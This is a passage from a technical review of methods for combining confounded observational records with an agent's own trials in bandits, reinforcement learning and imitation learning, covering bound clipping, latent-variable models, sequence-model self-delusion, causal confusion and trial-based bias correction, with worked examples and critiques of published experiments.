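In the clinic example this danger is small, because treatment 0 has an upper limit of 0.8 and a true mean of 0.4. A general remedy is to widen the bounds by a margin for sampling error. With 5,000 records, adding 0.021 to an upper limit makes it valid with 99% probability, and the switch in the clinic moves only from D = 0.20 to about D = 0.22. With 100 records the margin is 0.15, which would make many bounds too loose to be useful.

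Gong and colleagues build estimation error into the constraints from which they calculate their bounds, but their intervals can still be too narrow. Their method generates random causal models that fit the data and takes the lowest and highest mean reward among them. With too few models, these extremes fall inside the true limits, and clipping to them can exclude an arm's true mean reward.

### Checking for confounding once trials begin

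Once a learner has tried an arm, it can compare the arm's mean reward in its own trials with the mean in the past records. Bareinboim and colleagues mention this check in a footnote. Without confounding, the two means should agree up to sampling error.

In the clinic with D = 0.1, the check works quickly for treatment 0. The records show no recoveries in about 1,000 cases, but each trial succeeds with probability 0.4, so ten trials would almost certainly include a recovery. UCB-minus would never make those trials, but its trials of treatment 1 also provide evidence. They succeed 30% of the time, compared with 37.5% in the records, and that difference reaches two standard errors after about 160 trials. By then the learner could detect the discrepancy if it had kept its trial data separate from the records.

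The check can't show that records are safe to pool. A bias of 0.02 would take thousands of trials to detect, and it could still reverse the order of two similar arms. *Online Bandits with (Biased) Offline Data* (2024) proves that, without a known limit on the bias, no learner can be sure of improving on plain UCB. The natural bounds supply a limit, since an arm's mean reward in the records and its mean reward when imposed can differ by at most 1 − P(x). The section "Measuring the bias with a small experiment, or assuming a limit on it" covers tighter limits.

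A mismatch doesn't prove confounding either, because the patients may have changed since the doctors made the records. The natural bounds can sometimes distinguish the two explanations. With D = 0.1, no confounder could make treatment 1 succeed more than 50% of the time when imposed. If a long series of trials had a 60% success rate, the records would have to be incomplete or describe a different population, and the learner should stop using them even for bounds.

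## A model that marks each record as seen or done: the door and tiger experiments

The clipped UCB learner first turns the records into bounds and then applies those bounds to its own trials. Gasse and colleagues' learner instead works in one step, fitting a single model to the records and the trials together. Each row is labeled "seen" if another agent chose the action and "done" if the learner chose it. The method also covers problems in which actions change the situation and the learner observes only part of it.

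### What the label changes

The model contains a latent variable, Z, which means a variable that is part of the model but never appears in the data. It stands for whatever the demonstrator could see and the learner can't. In the door problem, where button A works on red and button B on green, Z plays the part of the light. Nobody tells the colourblind learner this. It knows only that Z has some number of possible values, and it has to estimate three tables:

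- q(z), how often each hidden value occurs
- q(y | x, z), how often pressing button x gives outcome y when the hidden value is z
- q(x | z), how often the demonstrator presses x when the hidden value is z

With these tables, the probability of a row depends on its label:

P(x, y | seen) = Σ_z q(z) · q(x | z) · q(y | x, z)

P(x, y | done) = q(x) · Σ_z q(z) · q(y | x, z)

The light and the door work the same way whoever presses the button, so both lines share the first two tables. The demonstrator's choice may depend on the light, z, but the learner can't see the light, so its choice, q(x), is outside the sum.

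Training looks for the tables that make all the rows together as probable as possible, which is maximum likelihood estimation. The learner then drops the demonstrator's table and calculates

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ_z q(z) · q(y = 1 | x, z)

This is the adjustment formula the clinic could use when its files included wealth, but with an estimated hidden variable in place of the recorded one. In problems with many steps, another table gives the probability of moving from one hidden value to the next under each action. The learner keeps a probability for each hidden value and updates it after every observation. It doesn't treat its own actions as evidence about the hidden value, because they are labeled "done".

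### How the records constrain the answer

Nobody recorded the light, so the records can't determine all three tables, but they rule out many combinations. For the demonstrator who presses A with probability 0.9 on red and 0.4 on green, any tables that reproduce the records must give a value of E[Y | do(x)] within the natural bounds, which are 0.54 to 0.84 for A and 0.24 to 0.94 for B. Every value within these bounds fits the records equally well, so choosing between them requires the trials.

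Gasse and colleagues suppose that the learner presses each button ten times and, by chance, each opens the door five times, although A is the better button. The trials alone give an estimate of 0.5 for both. The model raises the estimate for A to 0.54 and leaves B at 0.5, so the learner now chooses A. Raising the estimate makes the results of A's ten trials only about 3% less probable, whereas a model that kept A at 0.5 could not reproduce a large set of records.

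Ilse, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Interventional and Observational Data Using Causal Reductions*, derive the general rule for one-step problems with a limited set of actions and outcomes. With unlimited records, the maximum likelihood estimate is the trial average, moved to the nearest bound if it falls outside the bounds set by the records. Their most favourable case is a new drug that no patient in the records has taken. The records then give the exact recovery rate without the drug, so a trial needs only a treatment group and can recruit half as many people.

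With a limited number of records, the estimate can move slightly past the bound. For 512 records at their expected frequencies, the estimate for A is 0.539 after five successes in ten trials and would be 0.514 after 500 successes in 1,000. Enough trials can therefore correct a wrong bound, which never happens with a clipped index. Gasse and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods that calculate the bounds first.

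After ten trials of each button, the colourblind learner picks the wrong one about 19% of the time if it has no records and breaks ties at random. Using the bounds from this demonstrator's records reduces that to about 10%.

### Unbiased, or only consistent?

Gasse and colleagues prove two results. The first is that the maximum likelihood estimate is unbiased if Z has at least as many values as the environment has hidden states. They infer this from the fact that the true model is then among the candidates.

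The argument supports consistency, meaning that the estimate approaches the truth as the learner adds trials of every action, but it doesn't follow that the estimate is unbiased in small samples. In the door experiment, ten trials of A average 0.60 over many repetitions, but if we raise every result below 0.54 to 0.54 and lower every result above 0.84 to 0.84, the average becomes 0.635. For B it rises from 0.40 to 0.412. Despite this slight bias, the estimate is usually closer to the truth, and the typical (root-mean-square) error for A falls from 0.155 to 0.105.

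Naive pooling is also consistent when the set of observational records is fixed. If those records grow in proportion to the interventional trials, however, its estimate stays wrong, while the latent model's estimate still converges to the correct value.

Z must have enough possible values. If the model allowed only one, the demonstrator's choices could not depend on anything hidden, and the fit would return the naive pooled means. For one-step problems, Ilse and colleagues prove that Z never needs more values than there are actions, however many confounders there are, so two are enough for the door. No such bound is available for longer problems, where the number of hidden states may be unknown. Gasse and colleagues used 32 values in both experiments, which is ample for such small problems.

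The proof also assumes that training finds the best-fitting tables, which Gasse and colleagues acknowledge is hard in general. They use gradient descent, which improves the tables in small steps and can stop before reaching the best fit. In the extreme case where every hidden value starts with identical probabilities, each step changes them all alike, and the model can never represent a confounder. A random start prevents this but doesn't guarantee the best fit.

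The second result extends the natural bounds to sequences of actions, assuming unlimited records. The width of the interval is one minus the product of the probabilities with which the demonstrator chose each action in the sequence, given what the learner could see. If each probability is 0.8, the width is 0.20 after one step, 0.89 after ten and almost 1 after fifty. Using the same tables at every step may constrain the model more, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

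Gasse and colleagues conclude from these bounds that records give "strictly better generalization guarantees" than trials alone. This is true in the sense that the records rule out some models that would otherwise remain possible. But a learner with records won't necessarily earn more after a given number of trials, and in the experiments it sometimes earned less.

### Six demonstrators at the door

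The main comparison uses 512 observational records and a growing number of trials in which the learner chooses its buttons at random. Each setting is repeated with 10 different random seeds. Three learners share the same model and training procedure. One gets only the trials. Another gets the records and trials with every row labelled "done", which is naive pooling. The third gets the same rows with the correct labels. The last two differ only in the labels on the records, so any gap between their results comes from those labels.

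Gasse and colleagues score each learner by the deployed reward of the policy its model recommends and by the model's Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the model's predicted probabilities are correct and grows as they get worse. The divergence is measured over what a player pressing buttons at random would encounter, so it includes mistakes about buttons that the recommended policy never presses.

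In the main comparison, where the demonstrator is a "noisy good" agent halfway between perfect and random, they report that the latent model needed the fewest trials on both scores. They then repeat the experiment with five other demonstrators, from random to perfectly bad.

The table below shows what the three learners should do after ten trials of each button. These figures are calculated, not taken from Gasse and colleagues' paper, and they assume that training finds the best fit and that 512 records come out at their expected frequencies. "Halfway" is taken here to mean pressing the correct button three times in four on either colour. The "leans to A" demonstrator earns rewards only by pressing A, with the 55% success rate reported in the paper. The "leans to B" demonstrator is the one from the door section whose every press of B succeeds. A learner that uses only the trials errs 19%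 of the time in every row.

| Demonstrator | Mean when seen, A / B | Bounds for A | Bounds for B | Naive learner errs | Latent model errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy good | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.45 to 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.85 | 0% | 15% |
| Random | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.70 | 0% | 18% |
| Perfectly good | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 5% | 8% |
| Perfectly bad | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.40 | 5% | 8% |
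| Leans to A | 0.55 / 0.00 | 0.48 to 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.88 | 0% | 18% |
| Leans to B | 0.65 / 1.00 | 0.60 to 0.68 | 0.08 to 1.00 | 100% | 9% |

Naive pooling does better in five of the six rows when judged only by the choice of button. It fails completely in the sixth, and a learner that has only the records can't tell which row applies to it.

The **random** demonstrator ignores the light, so there is no confounding and the naive learner is right to pool the data. It gains 512 extra trials, about 256 of each button. The latent model must allow for confounding that isn't there, so it gets little more from the records than two wide intervals. Gasse and colleagues found it comparable to naive pooling here and slightly worse at times. In theory, the gap should be larger. Ten seeds may have been too few to show it, or training may have stopped near an unconfounded solution, which fits the records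 as well as any other inside the bounds.

A learner that knew the demonstrator was choosing at random could relabel the records as "done" and lose nothing. According to *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, this relabelling is justified if the learner could carry out the behaviour policy itself.

With a perfectly good or perfectly bad demonstrator, the records leave the two buttons tied, and the naive learner's own trials break the tie. The perfectly good demonstrator pressed A more often than B, so each new failure lowers A's pooled average by less than it would lower B's. This happens to favour A, the correct button.

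The two demonstrators should be equally useful to the latent model. One shows that A opens the door at least 60% of the time, and the other shows that B opens it at most 40% of the time. But Gasse and colleagues found that only the good demonstrator improved on trials alone, probably because they did so few runs. Cutting errors from 19% to 8% raises the average reward by about 0.02, and the standard error of that difference over ten seeds is about 0.03.

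With the demonstrator who leans to A, the naive learner always makes the right choice, but only because it wrongly believes that B never works, when B would open the door 40% of the time. Gasse and colleagues report that naive pooling earned very high reward here, and that the latent model predicted better but gained no reward advantage. This is hard to reconcile with their statement in the main text that the latent model outperforms or matches the others in all cases. With the demonstrator who leans to B, the naive learner kept choosing B until it had many trials, while the latent model recovered very early. It did so because the records confine A's chance of opening the door to between 0.60 and 0.68 (see the table), so it only has to find out whether B's chance is higher.

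The noisy good demonstrator is harder to reconcile with the reported results. If it errs equally on both colours, naive pooling should choose A from the start, so the latent model could not earn more reward. The reported improvement would make more sense with an uneven demonstrator, such as the one with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4.

The reward score doesn't show whether a naive learner has accurate estimates for the door or is just lucky, but the difference appears when the task changes. Suppose someone installs a third button that is known to open the door 80% of the time. After the perfect demonstrator's records and ten trials of each old button, the naive learner still estimates a reward of about 0.99 for A, so it keeps pressing A and earning 0.60. The latent model's estimate for A averages 0.66, so it would usually switch to the new button.

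### The tiger behind the door

The other experiment uses a standard problem from the 1990s. A player faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. The player can open a door or listen for the tiger. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, opening the treasure's door gives +10, and listening gives −1. When the player listens, a roar comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Each time the player opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door. The game lasts 50 steps.

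Opening a door earns a higher average reward than listening only if the player is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. After one roar the player is 85% sure, and opening a door loses 6.5 on average. After two roars from the same side the player is 97% sure, and opening the other door gains 6.7 on average. A good player therefore listens until it has heard two more roars from one side than from the other.

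The demonstrator knows where the tiger is and doesn't need to listen. There are again 512 records, but each is now a whole episode, and the number of trial episodes ranges from 1 to 8,192. Gasse and colleagues measure reward by training a separate agent inside the learned model and then having it play 100 real episodes, so the score also depends on how well that agent was trained.

When the demonstrator was good but noisy and trials were few, the latent model did significantly better than both naive pooling and the learner that used only trials. When the demonstrator acted at random, naive pooling learned fastest, the latent model came second, and the learner that used only trials came last.

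The very good demonstrator never opens the tiger's door, so in the records every opening earns 10, whatever the player heard beforehand. A learner that trusted these records alone could open a door at every step without listening. It would expect 500 over an episode but average −2,250. Its own trials correct this slowly, because only half of all blind openings meet the tiger, and listening looks better only once more than a tenth of the pooled openings do. The learner therefore needs a quarter as many blind openings of its own as there are openings in the records. In the experiment, naive pooling took too many risks, which greatly reduced its reward. The latent model also took too many risks with one, two or four trial episodes, but then recovered quickly. Until it has trials, the likelihood does not favour a cautious model over an optimistic one.

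The very bad demonstrator never opens the door with the treasure, so every opening in the records gives a reward of −100. The naive learner therefore learns that opening either door is bad and only listens, for a total reward of −51. That is poor compared with a policy that knows how the game works, but reasonable for a learner with little experience. With few trials, the latent model predicted outcomes more accurately than the naive learner but received less reward, because it began to open doors.

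In this game, a small error can lead to a bigger loss than a large one. A learner that estimates the accuracy of a roar at 92% when it is 85% will open a door after a single roar, expecting to gain 1.2 on average but losing 6.5. The naive learner is wrong about everything behind the doors but loses only 1 per step. With more trials, the latent model caught up, and it reached a good policy sooner than the learner that used only trials.

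Two other demonstrators are less extreme versions of the very good and very bad ones. The first sometimes opens the wrong door when the tiger is on the left, and the second sometimes opens the correct door when the tiger is on the right. Their results resembled those of the original two.

### Later versions, and a doubt about exploration

The slides *Using Confounded Data in Offline RL* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2022) add a gridworld, where an agent moves between squares, to the tiger problem. The 2023 journal version by Gasse and colleagues keeps the claim that correct use of confounded records improves learning whatever the demonstrator does, though the guarantee is again only asymptotic. Its finding that naive use makes learning less efficient is too broad as a general rule, because the 2021 experiments with random demonstrators are exceptions.

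No one seems to have independently replicated either experiment. The closest work is a set of simulations in which Ilse and colleagues fitted a related latent model to continuous treatments, such as doses. They combined 1,000 observational records with between 50 and 1,000 trials, and the records substantially reduced the number of trials needed in 13 of 15 simulated data sets. In one of the other two, adding the records made the model worse, and a model trained on about 30 trials alone matched one trained on 100 trials plus the records. Ilse and colleagues don't know whether the gains came from real constraints between the two kinds of data or only from the records making the fit more stable.

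Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, agree that ordinary model learning is inconsistent when the records omit a confounder. They correct the expected rewards without any trials, using proxy variables, which are recorded signs of the confounder. They assume that these proxies carry enough information about the confounder.

Azizi and colleagues object that maximum likelihood is poorly suited to exploration. Gasse and colleagues avoided the issue by having their learners choose trials at random. A learner that always pressed the button its current model rates higher might never find out that it was wrong about the other. With the random demonstrator's records, for instance, A's estimate can fall as low as 0.30 after a few unlucky trials. Such a learner would then switch to B, find that it yields 0.40, and keep pressing it. The records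 of the demonstrator with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 happen to prevent this, because they keep A's estimate at 0.54 or above.

Azizi and colleagues instead keep a probability distribution over all the models that the bounds allow. For each episode, they draw one model from it and follow that model's best policy, similar to how Thompson sampling chooses bandit arms. But they require the confounder to be redrawn at every step, so their method doesn't fit the tiger experiment, where the tiger stays in place while the player listens.

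## Sequence models that treat their own actions as evidence

The latent model needed a label on every row showing who pressed the button, because only the demonstrator's presses are evidence about the light. Sequence models usually have no such labels. They learn to predict the next item in a sequence from all the items before it, as language models do with words. A model trained on records of a demonstrator's actions and their results learns to predict what the demonstrator will do next. It can then be used as a policy by sampling an action from its prediction, carrying it out, adding the action and its result to the history, and repeating.

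*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows that using a sequence model to imitate a demonstrator fails when the demonstrator knew something the records leave out. When the model acts, its own actions enter the history, and it infers the same things from them as it would from the demonstrator's actions, which Ortega et al. call self-delusion.

### The prize or the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes. One holds a prize, worth +1, and the other holds a frog, worth −1. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. The demonstrator knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one.

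Half of the records read "box 1, prize" and the other half read "box 2, prize". A model fitted to them predicts that the demonstrator will open each box half the time and will find the prize either way. Both predictions are correct for the demonstrator, but when the model picks a box itself, it still predicts a prize with certainty and gets a frog half the time.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. If the model picks box 1, the two possible beliefs before it looks inside are

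P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 0.5

The logged and predicted rewards are both +1, but the reward in deployment is 0. The perfect demonstrator's records at the door caused the same problem by making every button seem certain to work.

Once the model has seen the content of the box, o, the two beliefs become

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

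P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ), the probability that someone who knew θ would choose a, drops out. The learner chose without knowing θ, so its choice is not evidence about θ. The action stays in the last factor because a frog in box 1 is different evidence about θ than a frog in box 2.

Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds a frog. The lower formula puts the prize in box 2 with certainty. The upper one gives both boxes probability zero, since a prize in box 1 rules out the frog and a prize in box 2 rules out a demonstrator opening box 1. No record contains a frog, so training does not determine what a neural network would do next.

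Dropping the factor is correct only because the prize was in place before the choice. If someone hid the prize in whichever box the player picked, the records would look the same, but picking box 1 would cause the prize to be there. The model therefore needs information about the causal order as well as the sequence. Ortega and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the mistake because its models take the action as an input and never assign it a probability.

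### A loss that strengthens the wrong belief

With noisier demonstrators and rewards, the error can build up over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues use a five-armed bandit in which the best arm wins 75% of the time and each of the others wins 25% of the time. The demonstrator plays the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

Suppose the learner tries arm 3 first. These probabilities imply the following beliefs that arm 3 is the best:

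| | Own action counted as evidence | Own action treated as imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After a win | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| After a loss | 0.33 | 0.08 |

In the middle column, playing arm 3 and losing still doubles the odds of arm 3 against any other arm, because the play multiplies them by 0.6/0.1 = 6 and the loss divides them by only 3. A learner that has become nearly certain of a wrong arm predicts a 55% win rate, the same as the demonstrator's, but wins 30% of rounds.

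Ortega and colleagues print three runs of 20 rounds for each method. In one run where the learner counted its actions as evidence, it played arm 3 eighteen times in a row, although arm 1 was the best. In all three runs where the learner treated its actions as interventions, it explored more and ended up playing mostly arm 1. The streak of 18 is odd because a learner with the stated probabilities never plays any arm with a probability above 0.6, so the chance of such a streak is about 1 in 10,000. The printed runs may have used a more consistent demonstrator.

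The correct method is a form of Thompson sampling. The learner draws a value of θ from the lower formula and does what the demonstrator would do if that value were true. Under broad conditions the learner's policy converges to the demonstrator's, including its mistakes, so here it would win 55% of rounds rather than 75%.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a version of this bandit for 2,000 steps with many combinations of demonstrator error and feedback error. The learner that treated its actions as interventions matched the demonstrator whenever the feedback was at all informative. The learner that treated its own actions as evidence switched abruptly between success and failure as the settings changed. In one failing case it repeated its first, random choice indefinitely, so it found the right arm in only about one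 episode in five.

The switch is abrupt because a learner stuck on a wrong arm can escape only if the results outweigh the false evidence from its own plays. With the demonstrator above, who is right 60% of the time, this requires feedback to be wrong in fewer than about 14% of rounds. With a demonstrator who is right 90% of the time, the limit drops to about 3%, so better demonstrators can make the records more misleading, as in the door example.

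### Factual and counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose training the model on live tasks with an expert who knows θ. In each round, the model predicts the expert's action and then samples its own. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the model incurs a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the expert's choice. This penalty is the counterfactual teaching signal. Only the model's action takes effect, and the model incurs a similar penalty based on the probability it gave to the result. This second penalty is the factual signal.

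Suppose the player gets a second turn with the same two boxes. During training, the model opens box 1 and finds the prize half the time, so it learns from the factual signal to predict a prize with probability 0.5. Whenever it finds a frog, the expert names box 2, so it learns from the counterfactual signal to switch. Once deployed, it averages a reward of 0 on the first turn and earns +1 on the second. It could not have learned to switch from the demonstrator's records, because they never include a frog. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained to convergence in this way treats its past actions as interventions.

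The expert must be available during training to answer in situations created by the model's own mistakes. An older method called DAgger has the same requirement, as Ortega and colleagues acknowledge. DAgger is meant to stop small errors from leading a learner into unfamiliar situations, so it matters less as the learner's predictions improve. When information is hidden, the expert is still needed however good the model is. Swamy and colleagues equate counterfactual teaching with another existing algorithm, FORWARD, when the penalty is logarithmic.

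The model must also learn to distinguish its own output from everyone else's. In a conversation, either party could have written any word, so each word needs a "seen" and a "done" version. For three binary items, this raises the number of possible histories from 8 to 64.

Records alone can't supply the counterfactual signal. If a record reads "box 1, prize" and the model picks box 2 in training, the record doesn't show what was in box 2. Switching to a record that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because that record comes from a game where the prize was in box 2. The model would again find a prize every time, however many records it had. Ortega and colleagues called learning from records alone an open problem that requires assumptions about the confounder.

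They also note that the model can safely condition on its own actions if there is no hidden confounder. With transparent boxes, for example, both parties would see the prize, and the action would add nothing to what the model knew about θ. Conditioning is also nearly safe if the observations soon reveal θ, which is why they expect self-delusion to have little effect in many practical domains.

### Training on records, then on the model's own games

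An expert may not be necessary if the model can act and receive the results. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) prove that retraining a model on its own actions and their real results removes the delusion, as long as the hidden state is drawn independently of those actions. After enough games with the two boxes, a retrained model predicts a prize with probability one half.

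Fine-tuning continues the training on the new games alone, so they can replace what the model learned from the old records. If the new games were instead pooled with the records, a model with 1,000 records and 1,000 games of its own would predict a prize 75% of the time, and it would need 49,000 games to get down to 51%.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of the first ten never change, and those of the last five are random in each game. A player flips one switch per turn, and the lock opens when all 15 are right. The experts in the records know the code, so they never flip a switch unnecessarily. A small transformer (the type of network used for language models) learned from these records and then from games it played itself. A third model learned only from games of random moves.

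| Training | Delusion measure | Games in which the lock opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert records | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert records, then own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | not reported | 0.05% |

The delusion measure is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted chance that the lock has opened and the true chance. A model that was certain of success when the true chance was one in four would score 1.3863. Fine-tuning reduced the measure by a factor of almost eight.

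The model hardly got better at opening the lock, though. The percentages match whole numbers of wins in 10,240 games, and if that was the sample size, the improvement is about 1.5 standard errors and could be due to chance. A player who gets the first ten switches right and flips each of the other five at most once passes through at most six of their 32 settings, so it opens the lock at most 18.75% of the time. Both the original and fine-tuned models win slightly less often than that, so fine-tuning seems to have corrected the model's predictions without teaching it to keep trying.

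The same paper describes a related error in which the hidden factor is the player's skill. In each of three rounds, a player picks a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. If the records come from random players, two thirds of the winning games start with a heart. A model asked to continue a winning game therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would play diamonds to the end if it started with one. It wins two thirds of its games, but it could win them all by always starting with a diamond. Retraining the model on its own wins raises the share of diamond starts from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, retraining the model twice in this way raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first.

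Both papers suggest that language models make these errors. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that guesses that a research paper's author is called Maxwell. People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model may later treat its own guess as fact. These examples illustrate the errors but don't measure them, and Douglas and colleagues left experiments on full-scale language models to future work.

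They do suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on their own outputs, may already reduce the problem. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding generated text to a training corpus as though people had written it would make the problem worse, because the model would relearn its own errors. The padlock games avoid this risk because they include the lock's actual response to each attempt.

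### Is "causal confusion" confounding?

Imitation learning has another problem that looks similar. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for several moments at a time, so the light predicts braking well, and the network learns to brake only when the light is on. If the dashboard were masked, the network would learn to brake for pedestrians instead and would drive better.

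de Haan and colleagues produced this effect by adding the previous action to the inputs in several standard control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the demonstrator's moves better but earned less when it played. They also cite driving experiments in which a network that saw the car's recent path predicted the driver better but had about twice as many collisions. They blame confounding by the previous state and action, which influence both the current inputs and the current action.

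Gasse and colleagues say this explanation is wrong, because the demonstrators in those experiments had no information that the learner lacked. They agree with Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), who argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the supposed confounder is fully observed and that the problem is covariate shift, meaning that the learner meets different situations in use than in the records. The learner's mistakes affect its later inputs. For example, a car that brakes by mistake turns on its brake light, detects the light and keeps braking.

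Suppose a pedestrian is in the road half the time, visible to both driver and camera, and the driver brakes exactly when one is there. Pedestrians arrive or leave in 5% of time steps, and the light shows whether the driver braked in the previous step. A network that copies the light agrees with the driver in 95% of the records, but never brakes if the light is off when it takes over. In the other 5%, where the light doesn't match the pedestrian's presence, the driver always responds to the pedestrian, so a network that fitted those records correctly would drive well. By contrast, no number of prize-or-frog records would show what happens when an uninformed player opens a box.

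Both sides have a point about the brake light. Drivers brake 95% of the time when the light is on, but they would brake only 50% of the time if someone switched it on at random, so the light alone is confounded with braking. That difference disappears once the pedestrian is among the inputs. Gasse and Spencer and their colleagues are therefore right by this report's definition, which requires an unrecorded factor. But the remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose doesn't depend on whether the problem is called confounding. They train one network that can use any subset of the inputs, then choose the subset by asking an expert or by measuring the rewards it earns in use. This could remove the brake light from the inputs, but it wouldn't cure self-delusion, because a learner in the five-arm bandit that ignored its past actions couldn't tell which arm had produced which reward.

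Spencer and colleagues concede that a truly unobserved confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data. Later authors mostly treat hidden confounding and causal confusion as separate problems. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls them orthogonal, and *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), which de Haan co-wrote, defines confounded imitation by a variable that the expert observes and the imitator does not. But *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) argues that the correlations behind causal confusion can also be modelled as confounding noise, so the terminology isn't settled.

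Hidden information can also lead a learner into situations missing from the demonstrations, as when an uninformed player finds a frog that no demonstrator ever found. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) separates the two faults with a problem that has only one choice, so errors can't accumulate. A sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time, and an exposed route succeeds only when there is no wind. In the records, the wind blows a quarter of the time, which makes the routes equally good, and the demonstrator takes whichever one they are facing. The learner can't see which way the demonstrator is facing, but it has a compass that the wind deflects.

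The compass predicts the demonstrator's choice, so an imitator learns to follow it. The imitator succeeds 69% of the time in the original conditions, but only 40% of the time if the wind changes to blowing 75% of the time. Always taking the sheltered route would succeed 75% of the time in both conditions. Tagor and colleagues prove that reweighting the records, a common remedy for covariate shift, produces the same compass-following policy.

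Conversely, removing the misleading input doesn't prevent errors from accumulating. In a simulated maze with wind and a similar compass, imitators that used the compass never reached the goal once the wind changed. A simple imitator that ignored the compass reached the goal in 78% of runs in a medium-sized maze, compared with 88% for the expert. In a large maze, it drifted off course more often and reached the goal in 40% of runs, compared with 56% for the expert.

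## Measuring the bias with a small experiment, or assuming a limit on it

The imitators in the last section had only someone else's records to learn from. A learner that can also run trials can compare the results with the records, measure the bias in the records, and correct for it.

Using a trial to correct the records gains nothing for a single arm. In the wealth example, the drug's recovery rate is 0.66 in the records. If the rate is 0.52 in the clinic's first trials, the records seem to be 0.14 too high, and the corrected rate is 0.66 − 0.14 = 0.52, which is the trial average. The records become useful when the bias is simpler than the rewards, so that a small trial can measure it for many kinds of patients at once, or when the learner knows in advance that the bias is small.

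### Fitting a correction to a small trial

Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, assume that the bias is simple. They consider two treatments, 0 and 1, and patients with recorded features s, such as age. Three functions describe the problem:

τ(s) = E[Y | do(1), s] − E[Y | do(0), s]

ω(s) = E[Y | 1, s] − E[Y | 0, s]

η(s) = τ(s) − ω(s)

Here τ is the true effect of treatment 1, ω is the apparent effect in the records, and η is the correction. With no recorded features, the wealth example has τ = −0.10, ω = 0.22 and η = −0.32.

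The clinic begins by fitting ω to the records with any flexible method, which gives an estimate ω̂. It then turns each trial participant's outcome into a rough measurement g of the effect. If e is the probability of getting treatment 1 in the trial, g is Y/e for participants who got treatment 1 and −Y/(1 − e) for the others. With e = 0.5, half of the participants contribute 2Y and the other half −2Y, so the average of g is the difference between the two mean outcomes, which is τ. Finally, the clinic chooses the weights θ̂ that minimise

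Σ (g − ω̂(s) − θᵀs)²

over the trial participants, where θᵀs is a weighted sum of the features, usually including a constant. The corrected estimate is

τ̂(s) = ω̂(s) + θ̂ᵀs

The measurements are noisy. In the wealth example, the average of g over N participants has a variance of 2.19/N, compared with 0.98/N for the difference between the two groups' recovery rates. The clinic could remove the excess variance by subtracting the trial's average recovery rate, 0.55, from every outcome before computing g.

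Kallus and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate approaches the true effect under several conditions. The trial must assign treatments at random, and people with the same features must respond in the same way inside and outside it. The records must cover everyone the trial covers, but the trial can leave out part of the population. The true correction η must be linear, and the features must vary enough within the trial to determine its weights. The squared error then shrinks at the rate at which ω̂ approaches ω or at one over the size of the trial, whichever is slower. Kallus and colleagues point out that requiring η to be linear is weaker than assuming no unmeasured confounding, since without confounding η would be zero, which is also linear.

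In their simulation, the trial covers feature values from −1 to 1, while the records run from about −3 to 3. The true effect, 0.75s² + 2s + 1, is curved, so a small trial would estimate it poorly outside its own range. But the correction is linear, −s (the paper prints s, which contradicts its own definition), so the method can learn it between −1 and 1 and apply it across the full range of the records.

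The gain depends on that difference in shape. If ω̂ is linear in the same features, least squares sets θ̂ to the trial's own coefficients minus those of ω̂. Adding ω̂ back leaves the trial's coefficients, so the records have no effect on the estimate. *Methods for Integrating Trials and Non-Experimental Data to Examine Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2023) describes a later method with a similar condition. That method is more precise than the trial alone when the predictors of the effect and the predictors of the bias are linearly independent.

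### Class sizes in Tennessee

For a test on real data, Kallus and colleagues used the Tennessee STAR experiment, which randomly assigned children to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils or regular classes of 22 to 25. They had first-grade test scores for 4,218 children. For the small trial, they drew between 10% and 50% of the 2,811 children from rural and inner-city schools, and included no urban or suburban children. They made confounded records from the remaining children by deleting the better-scoring half of those in small classes, so that small classes looked worse than they were. They also hid the type of area each school was in.

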